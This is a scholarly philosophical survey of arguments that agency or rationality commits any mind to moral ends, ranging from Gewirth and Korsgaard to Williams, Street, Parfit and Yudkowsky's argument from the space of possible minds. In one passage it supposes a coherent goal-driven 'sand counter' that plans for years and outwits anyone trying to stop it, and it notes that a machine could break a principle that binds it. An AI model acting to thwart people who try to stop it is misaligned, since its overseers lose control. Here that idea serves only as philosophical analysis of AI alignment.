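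The principle limits what agents may do to one another, so it affects their final goals only indirectly. The sand counter could go on counting, provided it didn't take over a village's water supply to cool its machinery. The madman could not achieve his goal without violating the principle. Gewirth's argument would therefore support the ends claim for goals that can't be pursued without attacking other agents, but not for most others.

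Beyleveld attaches great importance to the argument for step 6. Suppose an agent called Agnes says she has the right only because she is exceptionally clever. She then has to admit that she would lack the right if she were dull. But the reasoning up to step 5 relied only on her being an agent, so she would have to claim the right even if she were dull. Being an agent must therefore be enough to have the right, so every agent has it.

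Agnes might answer that the reasoning relied on her being this particular agent, the one whose purposes are her own. Beyleveld replies that she cannot understand herself as this agent without understanding herself as an agent. That seems true, but it doesn't settle whether her claim is supported by her being an agent or by her being this particular one.

### From needing something to having a right to it

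Many critics reject the step from 4 to 5. For example, two soldiers on opposite sides each need to stay alive to achieve any purpose they have. Each can take cover and hope the other misses without thinking that the other is wrong to shoot or has any reason to stop. A defender of Gewirth may say that a soldier who does not think the enemy ought to hold his fire concedes that the enemy may shoot. But Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent need not lay down any rule for others, whether it forbids or permits interference.

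Beyleveld thinks such critics mistake the argument for an appeal to self-interest. On his account, Agnes's needs determine what she must claim a right to, but she must claim rights in the first place because no agent can coherently reject the means-end rule. Under that rule, she must defend whatever every purpose requires, unless she is willing to accept damage to her ability to act. He then offers three arguments that an agent who accepts this requirement must also claim a right.

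To test them, suppose the sand counter never makes claims on other agents. It accepts the means-end rule and defends its power supply, but it treats people as it treats the tide: it predicts what they will do, keeps out of their way and builds a wall if it has to.

Beyleveld argues that Agnes cannot successfully defend her freedom if another agent, Brian, interferes with it, so she must hold that Brian ought not to interfere. The sand counter can agree if "ought" means only that its counting would go better without Brian's interference. It can also agree that Brian's projects would go better if it did not interfere with them. Neither statement gives anyone a reason not to interfere. If "ought" means that Brian has such a reason, the sand counter's need for him not to interfere does not show that he has one.

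He also argues from attitudes. Agnes must oppose interference, and he holds that claiming a right is the only judgement about interference that requires this opposition. But the sand counter opposes flooding just as firmly without thinking that the sea is violating its rights. Unlike the sea, Brian can understand a demand, so the sand counter could make a demand of him, but nothing so far shows that it must.

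In his most ingenious argument, Beyleveld imagines that Agnes becomes impartial and treats Brian's need to defend his freedom as she treats her own. She would then have to grant Brian rights against her. Since impartiality only extends to Brian the attitude she already has towards herself, he infers that this attitude amounted to claiming a right all along. But Agnes is the one who ought to act in both cases. She ought to defend her own freedom and, if she is impartial, Brian's too. Agnes would have a right against Brian only if Brian had an obligation, and her becoming impartial does not give him one.

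So Gewirth's argument seems to fail for an agent that makes no claims, but it is much more successful against agents who complain. If someone says "You had no right to do that to me", and means more than that they disliked it, we can ask what gives them a right not to be treated that way. If they answer that they are a person with purposes of their own, they have to recognise the same right in others. Nearly all human beings complain in this way at some time. Beyleveld also argues that anyone who already thinks all agents deserve equal concern and respect must accept Gewirth's principle, even if the step to rights for all agents fails. The principle would then bind only agents with that commitment.

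Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic and used a proof assistant, a program that verifies each inference, to reconstruct it as valid after minor repairs. They say they do not aim to defend his theory. A proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from given premises and definitions, but someone who denies that needing a thing commits an agent to claiming a right to it can still reject whichever premise or definition links the two.

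Their paper also discusses András Kornai's 2014 proposal to make an artificial general intelligence safe by building Gewirth's principle into it. *Safety without alignment* (2023) similarly holds that the principle binds any human or artificial general intelligence, if we accept the argument. But a mind can break a principle that binds it, and a machine that did so might be inconsistent but still quite effective. Kornai's machine would respect people's rights because its designers had made it follow the principle, so its good behaviour wouldn't show that reason alone had produced it.

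### Korsgaard on ends and identities

Korsgaard's 1997 paper on instrumental reason starts from the means-end rule that Gewirth's defenders rely on. She describes a man called Howard who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but who refuses because he has a horror of injections. It is natural to call him irrational, but if a person's end is simply whatever he is most inclined to pursue, Howard's end is to avoid injections, and he is pursuing it very efficiently. On that view of ends, nobody could violate the means-end rule.

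Finlay gave up the means-end rule over a similar difficulty. Korsgaard concludes instead that having an end takes more than wanting or pursuing something. Howard must have committed himself to a longer life for it to give him a reason to have the injections even while he is afraid of them. On her view, an agent who follows the means-end rule already claims the authority to decide which of its desires count as reasons. She thinks this authority must be based on norms for choosing ends.

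A Humean can accept most of this argument but reject its last step. An agent can violate the means-end rule only if it has ends that persist when its inclinations waver, and it can acquire such ends by making a decision and sticking to it. Korsgaard considers someone who commits himself to an end at a given moment, for no further reason, and calls this a heroic existentialist act. The sand counter could commit to counting sand in this way, though it may be an odd way to live. Her argument gives the means-end rule a better justification and so supports the validity claim, but it doesn't show that reason favours some ends over others.

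For that she has another argument. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, a series of lectures that she developed into a book in 1996, starts from the fact that human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. The argument in the book runs roughly as follows:

1. A reflective being cannot act on a desire just because it has one. It has to endorse the desire as a reason.
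2. To endorse some desires and reject others, it needs a description under which it values itself, such as being a parent, a teacher or a citizen. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
3. It can give up any particular identity of this kind, but if it gave them all up, it would have no reasons to do anything.
4. Its need for such identities comes from its humanity, by which she means its nature as a reflective being that needs reasons in order to act.
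5. So if it treats any of its identities as a source of reasons, it must also value its own humanity.
6. Reasons are not private, so it must value humanity in others too.

Korsgaard concludes that "Enlightenment morality is true". If she is right, every reflective agent must value reflective agents for their own sake, so the ends claim is also true.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a comment on Korsgaard's lectures, Nagel (1996) asked why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could passively observe its own beliefs and actions. He also asked why it must decide on the basis of reasons, which imply something general or law-like, and how it works out what those reasons are. The question about passivity matters for minds unlike ours, because such a mind might notice its desires, predict what they will make it do, and never feel any need to approve of them. Korsgaard can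 say that this mind would not really be acting, but it might still carry out elaborate plans.

The step from needing an identity to valuing one's humanity is also open to doubt. A stamp collector must be able to care about stamps, but it doesn't follow that he values this ability as the source of the stamps' value, since he may value only the stamps. Korsgaard later wrote in *Valuing Our Humanity* that when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. Sidgwick's strict egoist had avoided this kind of conclusion by declining to say that his happiness was good absolutely.

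To extend the value of humanity to other people, Korsgaard draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no one could have a language that only they could understand. If you speak to me in a language I know, I cannot hear your words as mere noise. She argues that I also cannot hear mere noise when you ask me to stop tormenting you, because you have given me a reason. The comparison shows that I can understand your reason, but I can do that without sharing it. Each of the two soldiers knows why the other is shooting, and this gives neither of them a reason to help.

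### The Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, who also commented on the lectures, argued that practical identities could create obligations to do terrible things. He imagined an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code demands something hideous, the Mafioso is tempted to refuse, but he goes through with it because he could not live with himself otherwise. He has stepped back from his desires, consulted the identity under which he values himself, and acted on it. If obligation comes from practical identity, he seems to have an obligation to commit the crime.

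Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso does, in a sense, have this obligation. But she argued that he has a deeper obligation to give up his role, because it conflicts with the value of humanity, on which all his identities depend. Reflection has its own rule, which is to keep asking until we reach an answer that leaves no further question. She said the Mafioso would have reached morality if he had followed this rule.

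This is a good answer to a Mafioso who has never thought about why honour matters to him, but it is less convincing for one who has thought about it at length. He may conclude that he values his own power to choose a code and live by it, and still see no reason to value that power in a shopkeeper who owes him money. Korsgaard's argument that valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing the shopkeeper's depends on the claim that reasons cannot be private. Sharon Street later described similar characters whose values are monstrous but perfectly coherent.

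### Velleman's weaker version

David Velleman tries to derive less from agency. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly realising that you don't know what you are doing. You stop until you remember or think of something else to do. Velleman takes this to show that action has a built-in aim of doing what makes sense to oneself. He compares agents to actors who improvise the part of themselves and ask what it would make sense for their character to do next.

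In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman argues that the aim of making sense of oneself favours morality without guaranteeing it. People find it easier to make sense of themselves when they also make sense to those around them, so they tend to develop shared values and common ways of treating one another. Over time this pushes them in a broadly moral direction. But an agent can understand himself extremely well without being good, as Cohen's Mafioso does.

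Velleman also allows that agents can make sense of themselves in different ways. As Ferrero notes, some may look for a story about their lives and others for a psychological explanation of their behaviour, and on Velleman's view nothing in agency itself determines which they should choose.

Velleman's modesty makes his view easier to believe, but it also means the view supports only a restricted version of the convergence claim. If he is right, agents who live together and need to understand one another will tend to develop compatible values. That pressure comes from living among others, so there is no reason to expect it in a solitary mind. The sand counter's life already makes complete sense to it, because it knows why it counts each grain.

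### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch thought that all these theories share a flaw. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), he imagines a shmagent, a being much like an agent but without the aim that the constitutivist says all agents must have. When Korsgaard tells it that it cannot act without trying to constitute itself as a unified agent, it answers, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," and is happy to perform shmactions instead of actions.

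Enoch objects by comparing agency to chess. Someone who moves a bishop any way but diagonally is not playing chess, but this gives people a reason to follow the rules only if they have a reason to play, which the rules do not provide. If agency is similar, its standards bind only those who have a reason to be agents. That reason would have to come from something other than agency, so the nature of agency could not be the ultimate source of what we ought to do.

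Velleman and Ferrero reply that nobody can stand outside agency the way a person can stand outside chess. Ferrero gives two reasons. First, agency includes every other activity, since playing chess, leaving a game and deciding whether to take it up are all things an agent does. Second, any inquiry into the value of agency is itself an exercise of agency, because someone who asks whether there is reason to be an agent is looking for reasons to act. People can deliberately leave agency by going to sleep or even killing themselves, but they must use their agency to choose and carry out the means of leaving.

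A shmagent who argues is therefore already an agent. A being truly indifferent to reasons might produce the same sounds by chance, but Ferrero thinks this would matter no more than a parrot reciting the objection.

Enoch had anticipated part of this reply. He suggested that even if the shmagent cannot leave the game, it might play half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero answers with the case of a chess player forced to play at gunpoint. She may make all the right moves without really trying to win, but her pretence is itself an intentional action. Likewise, anyone who only pretended to be an agent would have to be an agent to pretend.

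In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) observed that constitutivism seemed to be gaining ground, and replied that a standard does not have authority just because we cannot escape it. If we found that we could never stop playing chess, we could still ask whether we had any reason to try for checkmate. Enoch also thought it did not matter that a real shmagent could not state the challenge without becoming an agent. We can raise it ourselves, since a sceptic's job is to reveal a problem in what we already believe, and he can do this without holding a position of his own.

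Ferrero has a partial answer to the chess example. Someone trapped in a game can step back and judge it by standards from outside the game, but nobody can step back from the practice of asking for reasons while still asking for one. This makes agency a special case, but it shows only that we cannot question these standards without relying on them, and one can still doubt whether that makes them correct. Ferrero concedes that constitutivism may disarm the shmagent without refuting it, and that agency might fail its own test. An agent that asks whether it has reason to be an agent might find that it does not, and would then, paradoxically, have a reason to immediately stop responding to reasons.

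Beyleveld rejects the demand for a further reason because he thinks that an agent who asks why it should care about understanding itself as an agent is already attributing motives to itself, and so cannot coherently imply that it is not an agent. Paakkunainen (2018) instead argues in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* that agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems right as a general point. For example, a man may have had no good reason to become a father, but his son still gives him reasons to come home in the evening. However, those reasons seem to come from the son's needs, and a constitutivist has to show that agency alone can provide something comparable.

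### How much agency a mind needs

Ferrero defends only the claim that agency is inescapable, and leaves open whether substantive norms follow from it. He distinguishes the general concept of agency, which all sides share, from particular conceptions such as Korsgaard's self-constitution and Velleman's self-understanding. A shmagent who rejects self-constitution may be rejecting only Korsgaard's conception, and could still be an agent by everyone else's standards. Ferrero suspects that the general concept is too thin to yield substantive norms, and that constitutivists will need a richer conception.

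This creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes to derive the ends claim from agency. On a thin conception, an agent is anything that has goals and chooses means to them. Almost any mind that acts would be an agent in this sense, and the means-end rule plausibly applies to all such minds, which gives the validity claim some support. But the sand counter is also an agent in this sense, and being one doesn't require it to care about anything except sand. On a richer conception, an agent must also value its own humanity or claim rights against others. Morality may well follow from that, but a mind could then be very good at getting what it wants without being an agent.

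Ferrero's own definition of a full agent lies between these. It includes the ability to respond to reasons and the ability to give reasons to others and ask for theirs. A sand counter that never talked to anyone might lack the second ability and so count as a shmagent. Ferrero sees no basis for expecting a being indifferent to reasons to behave much like an agent. That is plausible if the being is indifferent to every kind of reason, but the silent sand counter responds to evidence and chooses effective means. It could plan for years, repair its machinery and outwit anyone who tried to stop it, and calling it a shmagent would not give it a reason to stop.

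## Reasons that depend on what an agent cares about, 1967 to 2017

The arguments from agency were meant to show that an agent like the sand counter fails by the standards of reason itself. Rem Edwards had already argued, in *On Being ‘Rational’ About Norms* (1967), that anyone who bases absolute norms on rationality needs one conception of rationality that holds for everyone, and that no such conception is available. Any conception that could justify a person's ultimate norms, he thought, already contains values. Suppose a philosopher says that the right principles are those people would choose if they were free, enlightened and impartial. Only someone who values freedom, enlightenment and impartiality has reason to accept the principles on that basis. A strict egoist can agree that impartial people would choose utilitarianism and still reject it because he is not impartial.

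Edwards is right that such an argument will not persuade the egoist. But he also counts logic as value-laden, and the inference to Z was valid even though the Tortoise refused to make it. So a standard can express a value and still hold for people who reject it. To refute the ends claim, Edwards would have to show that standards for goals, unlike those of logic, do not hold for people who reject them.

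Philippa Foot found a standard that applies to people who reject it and yet seems to give them no reason to comply. In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), she considered the rule of etiquette that one should answer an invitation written in the third person in the third person. The rule doesn't stop applying to a man because he thinks etiquette is silly. Even so, hardly anyone would call him irrational for ignoring it. Kantians believe that moral rules have an authority over reason that etiquette lacks, and Foot argued that they had never explained what this authority is. She concluded that an amoralist, who understands moral claims and is unmoved by them, may be a villain without being irrational. She didn't think this left morality defenceless, since people can fight for justice as volunteers and need not be conscripts. (She later changed her mind, and argued in *Natural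 Goodness* (2001) that acting well is part of practical rationality.)

If Foot is right about etiquette, establishing the ends claim requires showing that a moral rule gives every agent a reason to follow it, not only that the rule applies to every agent.

### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams argued that nothing can give an agent a reason unless it connects with something the agent already cares about. In *Internal and external reasons*, reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), he distinguished two interpretations of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the statement is true only if the person has some motive that the action would serve, while on the external interpretation it can be true whatever the person's motives are.

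Williams calls everything that can motivate an agent the agent's "subjective motivational set", or S. It includes desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to value things, none of which need be selfish. An agent has an internal reason to do something if sound deliberation could lead from the agent's S to a motive for doing it.

Not every desire in S provides a reason. In Williams's example, a man who wants gin drinks petrol from a gin bottle, believing it is gin. His desire and his belief explain why he drinks it, and relative to his false belief he acts rationally. Yet Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol. The man only believes he has one. People can also have reasons they know nothing about. If a footbridge is rotten, a traveller who wants to stay alive has a reason to keep off it, even if it looks sound.

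For Williams, deliberation covers much more than finding means to ends. A person may work out how to fit two projects into one week, which of two conflicting desires matters more, or what would count as the entertaining evening they want. Imagination can also change what people want. A man who supports some political change may lose his enthusiasm once he pictures it in detail, and another person's description may give him a new desire. Williams thinks there is no sharp line between this kind of thinking and inspiration or conversion, so it is often unclear exactly what an agent has reason to do.

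This lets Williams recognize more reasons than people sometimes suppose, but his view still has uncomfortable consequences. Suppose a man needs medicine and has no interest in his health. We may still say he has a reason to take it, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. But if he really lacks the interest, has no false beliefs, and could not acquire the interest by deliberating from any other motive, Williams accepts that he has no reason to take the medicine.

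To test the external interpretation, Williams borrows Owen Wingrave from a story by Henry James. Owen's family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride demands it. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they would not withdraw the statement on learning that nothing in his S could lead him to do so. Williams argues against them as follows:

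1. If something is a reason for action, people must sometimes be able to act for that reason, and it must then help to explain what they do.
2. An external reason is supposed to exist whether or not the agent has any relevant motive. So its existence alone can't explain an action. If there was such a reason for Owen to enlist, it was there all the time he had no motive to do so.
3. Owen's *belief* that family honour is a reason to enlist might explain his enlisting. But a man who believes this already has a disposition to act on it, so he now has an internal reason.
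4. The defender of external reasons must therefore explain how Owen could come to hold the belief, and gain the motive with it, by considering the matter correctly. Being carried away by his family's rhetoric would not count.
5. Correct deliberation has to start from motives Owen already has. If it could lead from them to the new motive, he had an internal reason all along. If it could not, he has nothing to deliberate from.

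Williams concludes that statements about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. We can still call a person cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and say that things would be better if he changed. But Williams calls it "bluff" to add that the person is irrational when nothing he cares about could lead him to change.

The argument depends mostly on its last two steps, which John McDowell disputed in "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995). He accepted that Owen would have to come to see the matter correctly, but denied that deliberation must bring him there. Someone with a bad upbringing may need something more like a conversion, and could afterwards see reasons that were there before. This position is possible, and it clearly separates the ends claim from the persuasion claim, since it allows reasons that no argument could get the person to recognise.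 But it also gives up the charge of irrationality, because the unconverted person may have reasoned perfectly well from what he does see, even though he fails to see something.

### How far deliberation can reach

Korsgaard challenged the same steps with a different argument in *Skepticism about practical reason*, first published in 1986. She distinguished content scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason alone can tell us what to do, from motivational scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason alone can move us to do it. She argued that motivational scepticism gives us grounds to limit what reason can require only if we have already decided, for other reasons, that there are no principles of pure practical reason.

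She agrees with Williams that a reason must be able to motivate, but only in the sense that it must be able to motivate a *rational* person, and people are not always rational. Rage, grief or illness may prevent someone from acting on a reason, even a reason to take the obvious means to an end. So a consideration can be a reason for someone even if it doesn't motivate them.

Williams could accept this much, since he also asks what an agent would want after deliberating well. Korsgaard's main objection is that he assumes deliberation can use only the agent's particular ends and desires. A capacity to be moved by principles of pure reason might belong to the S of every rational being. If it does, every rational being has an internal reason to act on those principles, and Williams's argument rules out nothing that Kant wanted. We can't know which conclusions an agent could reach by deliberating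 from their S until we know which principles of deliberation there are.

Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, thinks this leaves a mystery. Korsgaard can explain why a rational consideration fails to move someone by pointing to grief or rage, but when it succeeds, she says only that the person is rational. Russell compares this to explaining that a flame failed to light a piece of wood because the wood was damp, which leaves open how flames ever make dry wood burn. A Humean can answer the corresponding question about action by saying that reasons get their power to move us from desires we already have. Korsgaard replies that we don't ask for a special mechanism to explain how a good argument convinces a rational person. Russell rejects this comparison between belief and action because acting, unlike believing, changes the world.

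The Humean answer is less complete than Russell suggests. If Dreier is right that no further desire could make the man reach for his persimmon, Humeans also rely on something beyond particular desires, a disposition to take the means to one's ends. Their advantage is that we see this disposition in practically everything that acts, while we have no such evidence that every reasoning mind can be moved by a moral principle regardless of what it wants. Korsgaard shows that Williams has not ruled out such a capacity. To show that the sand counter has it, or is irrational without it, she needs her later arguments about identity and humanity.

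### What fully rational people would all want

Michael Smith tried to give each side what it wanted in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, describes the problem of the title as a conflict between three claims, each plausible on its own:

- Moral judgements express beliefs about objective moral facts.
- Moral judgements motivate people.
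- Beliefs cannot motivate anyone by themselves.

Judgement internalism is a claim about the motivation of people who sincerely judge an act to be right, whereas Williams's thesis that all reasons are internal is about which reasons people have. Smith accepted a qualified form of judgement internalism, which holds that someone who judges an act to be right either has some motivation to do it or is being irrational.

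Smith's solution was that to believe I have a reason to do something is to believe that I would want myself to do it if I were fully rational. If I believe this and don't want to do it, my desires don't fit my belief, and a rational person would acquire the missing desire. A belief can therefore lead to a new motive without itself being a desire. Smith mostly followed Williams on what "fully rational" means. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Smith added that the person must not be suffering from depression or similar conditions, and must want their desires to form a coherent and justified whole.

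A Humean could accept everything so far. But Smith also held that people have reasons only if all fully rational people would end up with the same desires. This resembles the convergence claim, but it concerns only ideally rational people, and a capable mind might learn and reflect for a very long time without becoming ideally rational.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, begins by asking what this agreement would consist in. Two people who want the same one of them to have the larger slice of cake agree about how things should turn out, while two who each want the larger slice for themselves disagree about that but want the same kind of thing. Smith had this second, self-regarding form of agreement in mind. Sobel also warns against settling for trivial agreement. All rational agents may want to avoid mistakes, but this would not make them agree about morality.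 One could also guarantee agreement by calling deliberation correct only if it reached approved conclusions. Smith wanted something more interesting, so he described correct deliberation without mentioning its results.

Tastes seem to be a problem, because nobody expects full rationality to make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith answered that a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to visit a bar with good wine if he preferred wine. People with different tastes can thus agree about what to do in each set of circumstances.

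Sobel accepts that this deals with tastes, but he does not think it deals with ideals. He takes the distinction from Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he ever came to like it. Gibbard also opposed cruelty, and wanted not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. To reach the agreement Smith has in mind, fully rational people would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all the ideals, including personal ones. A person may want to dress fashionably even when he doesn't feel like it, without thinking that people who dress badly are irrational. It is hard to see how information or coherence would remove every ideal of this kind.

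Sobel also denies that reasons need any such agreement. Smith argued that without it, two people who discussed reasons would be talking about different things, because each would mean reasons relative to himself. Sobel replies that they could both be discussing a third person's reasons, and one of them could be wrong, just as one of them could be wrong about how red wine affects her body. Smith also thought that desires a person merely happens to have are too arbitrary to justify anything. Sobel replies that Humeans deny this. He imagines a woman who deliberates perfectly and then discovers that other perfect deliberators want different things. On Smith's view she has no reasons at all, not even a reason to avoid pain or to choose the ice cream she likes over one that disgusts her.

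The remaining question is whether fully rational people would agree. Smith points to the history of moral argument, in which people have sometimes settled disagreements that once looked permanent. Sobel answers that much of this consensus came from poor arguments, and from arguments addressed to people in no position to object. It also arose mostly among people who already shared a moral vocabulary and education, and it often relied on religious authority. Smith needs agreement among all *possible* agents, however different their starting points, since otherwise "we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". Evidence for that would have to include cases where good arguments alone led radically different cultures to agree.

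Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) called this part of his earlier book "a failure". He imagines that everyone who exists wants only as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would still be an accident, because people who wanted something else could have existed. So the agreement has to hold among all possible beings whose desires survive rational criticism, and something about rational criticism has to explain it.

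Smith's book had relied on moral argument to bring ideal reasoners into agreement. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each make their moral views as coherent as they can and carefully consider the other's objections. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. At least one of them must have started from premises that do not deserve belief. But Smith can't say which without already knowing what is worth wanting, and he was supposed to learn that from what ideal reasoners agree on. He still believes that all reflective agents have the same moral obligations, but he now argues for this from the nature of agency, which makes him a constitutivist.

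### Pain on a future Tuesday

Smith had difficulty finding a principle of reason that could rule out a coherent set of desires. Derek Parfit thought he had an example of such a set that anyone would rule out. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes, he describes a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him in the normal way.

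The man has no false beliefs. He knows that pain on a Tuesday will hurt just as much as on any other day, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that Tuesday is only a day in the calendar. Parfit calls his indifference to pain on future Tuesdays irrational because the day on which a pain falls is no reason to mind it less. A person who cares more about the near future than the distant future may also be making a mistake, but one can at least imagine nearness mattering.

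If this is right, Hume was wrong to say that only false beliefs make a preference unreasonable, and at least a small part of the ends claim is true. That small part would resemble Broome's rational requirements of indifference. A norm against arbitrary lines requires a person who cares about pain to care about it on every day of the week, but it doesn't require a mind that cares only about sand to care about pain.

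### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street defended the man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She observed that Parfit tells us very little about him, and that our judgement depends on how we fill in the rest of his life. According to "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), a blog post in reply, she distinguishes two ways of doing so.

Suppose the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets what he arranged on Monday. A surgeon can operate on him either this Tuesday without anaesthetic or on Wednesday with one, and he has booked Wednesday. On Monday, he counts Wednesday's discomfort as a loss of 1 and Tuesday's agony as no loss, so he will pay a fee worth 0.5 to move the operation to Tuesday. Early on Tuesday, with the agony a few hours away, he counts it as a loss of 100 and will pay another 0.5 to move the operation back.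 He ends up with his original appointment and is 1 poorer. If he foresees this on Monday, he may pay the surgeon to ignore whatever he says on Tuesday. A Humean can explain what has gone wrong as a conflict between the man's attitudes at different times, without supposing that Tuesdays matter independently of what anyone cares about.

Street's other version of the man is coherent all week. When Tuesday comes he has the sensations that other people call agony, but he doesn't mind them, and on Wednesday he has no regrets. Some patients given morphine similarly say that they still feel the pain but that it no longer bothers them. Such a man would be very strange, but Street argues that he makes no mistake. She suggests that we think he must be making one because we keep imagining someone like ourselves, who would be screaming on Tuesday and full of regret.

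A follower of Parfit can answer that this is no longer Parfit's man, who minds pain on Tuesdays as much as anyone. The blog post argues for a third way of understanding him. One possibility is a man who hates the pain while it lasts and would do almost anything to end it, but who never thinks, even during it, that he should have arranged his week differently. His earlier and later selves therefore do not disagree about the plan. This seems to be the best test of the dispute, because his attitudes may be coherent even though his Tuesdays are terrible. Many people will feel sure that he had a reason to choose Wednesday. Street would say that if his attitudes are coherent, nothing makes it true that he had one.

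Her wider argument uses characters she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. They are fully informed, make no mistakes in logic or in choosing means to their ends, and have values that fit together perfectly. One, whom John Rawls invented in *A Theory of Justice*, spends his life counting blades of grass. Another cares about clasping his hands. The most disturbing, a Caligula whom Gibbard imagined in 1999, wants above all to make other people suffer and would not change this aim however long he reflected. Street accepts that this Caligula has most reason to torture people.

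She thinks this is easier to accept once we see how little it implies. No human tyrant is likely to be this coherent. The historical Caligula presumably wanted affection, feared death and had confused ideas about his victims, so he may well have had internal reasons to stop. The imaginary Caligula would be far more alien. We have excellent reasons of our own to condemn him and lock him up, and his reasons for torturing people don't give us any reason to help him. We can also still call his acts immoral, as long as we don't assume that their immorality gives him a reason to refrain. Foot had said much the same about a villain who ignores morality.

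### What each side must accept

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that views like Street's fail on a much simpler case. If all reasons come from what an agent would want after deliberating well, then a person who would still not care about some future agony has no reason to want to avoid it. Parfit thought everyone has such a reason, so he concluded that some reasons do not come from what the agent would want.

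A Humean may reply that a person in agony will want it to stop, and that this later desire already gives him a reason today. Nagel's argument for taking the Italian lessons relied on a similar idea. But a person might not care about his later desires either. A Humean who says that he must care about them adopts a principle about what rational agents must care about, which concedes part of Parfit's view. Humeans who reject the principle have to accept that such a person has no reason to avoid the agony, just as Williams accepted that the man with no interest in his health had no reason to take his medicine.

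Parfit also claimed that if there are no objective truths about what we have reason to want and to do, then nothing matters. Street and several other philosophers he had criticised replied in *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a 2017 volume edited by Peter Singer. In her chapter, "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", Street agrees that nothing matters independently of what anyone values. But she thinks things matter to the beings who value them, and that this is the only kind of mattering we ever needed. Parfit's replies grew so long that they became a third volume of his book, published the same year. Sepielli, who reviewed Singer's collection, found many of the essays defensive.

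Street also thinks that moral realists cannot explain how they would know the moral truths they believe in, which do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. She argues that evolution and the other causes of our values had nothing to do with tracking an independent truth about what matters. Caligula, the grass counter and the hand clasper are as coherent as we could hope to be, yet the realist believes they have all missed the truth. Street compares the realist to someone with a lottery ticket, who should expect to have lost without some special reason to think the ticket is the winning one.

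*Moral lottery* (2011) replies that the comparison assumes equal odds without justification. We know that every lottery ticket has the same chance because we know how lotteries work, but we have no similar reason to treat every possible system of values as equally likely to be correct. A realist may reasonably think it far more likely that torture is bad than that it is good. This shows that a realist can remain confident without contradiction, but Caligula can make the same argument with "good" and "bad" reversed and be just as consistent. The realist and Caligula are like the reasoners with different priors about the barrel, except that no further evidence will bring them closer to agreement.

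So a realist has to accept that a fully informed and perfectly coherent mind might be wrong about what is worth wanting and have no way to find out. Anyone who also calls such a mind *irrational* needs an account of rationality that includes recognizing truths about what is worth wanting. Edwards would say that this account already contains the values in question.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, grants for the sake of argument that we know many truths about what we ought to do, and that they hold independently of our minds. He argues that knowing these truths still does not settle what to do. Even if Caligula became completely certain that he ought not to torture people, he could still ask whether to torture them, much as the man with the invitation can know exactly what etiquette requires and still wonder whether to comply.

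## The argument from the space of all possible minds, 2008 to 2014

Caligula and the grass counter are human beings with strange values. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was trying to work out how to build an artificial intelligence with good goals, asked about a much wider range of minds, including any that the laws of physics would let someone build. He was arguing against people who thought a sufficiently advanced AI would discover morality for itself, so nobody would have to design it in. Some believed they already knew which morality it would discover, while others, including Yudkowsky himself in 1996, hoped it would arrive at virtues humans had never thought of.

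In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he replies with two arguments against the persuasion claim. One appeals to the enormous number of possible minds, and the other to the fact that minds are physical systems. He presents them together, but they are not equally strong.

### Counting minds

The argument from numbers comes from *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, which Yudkowsky had published the day before. He pictures all human beings as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. Humans resemble each other closely because they share one brain design, while two artificial minds might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. He then considers only minds whose full specification takes a trillion bits or fewer. There could be about two to the power of a trillion of these, a number with some 300 billion digits. Each one is a chance for a statement about all of them to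 be false, or for a statement that at least one of them has some property to be true. "Every mind would accept this argument" is a statement about all of them, so we should expect at least one exception.

This would be overwhelming if each mind had a small, independent chance of rejecting the argument. If that chance were one in a million, the probability that 10 million minds all accepted the argument would be about 1 in 22,000. For two to the power of a trillion minds, it would be practically zero.

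But a statement about a vast class can be true because of something all its members have in common. Every number divisible by four is even, for example. Similarly, for every mind that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s by a fixed procedure, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. We can construct this sequence by making each digit the opposite of what the mind predicts, much as Cantor constructed a number missing from any list.

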